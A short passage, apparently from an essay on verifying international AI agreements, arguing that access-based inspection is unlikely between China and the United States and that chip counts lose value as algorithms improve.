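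All these measures require access to a company's records, models or staff. An American regulator could demand that access from American developers, and evaluators already have some of it at Anthropic. China and the United States are unlikely to grant it to each other's inspectors. The two governments could more easily count chips and watch for large data centres, but better algorithms make chip counts less informative every year. A treaty that relied on those counts would therefore be easier to verify now than in two years.
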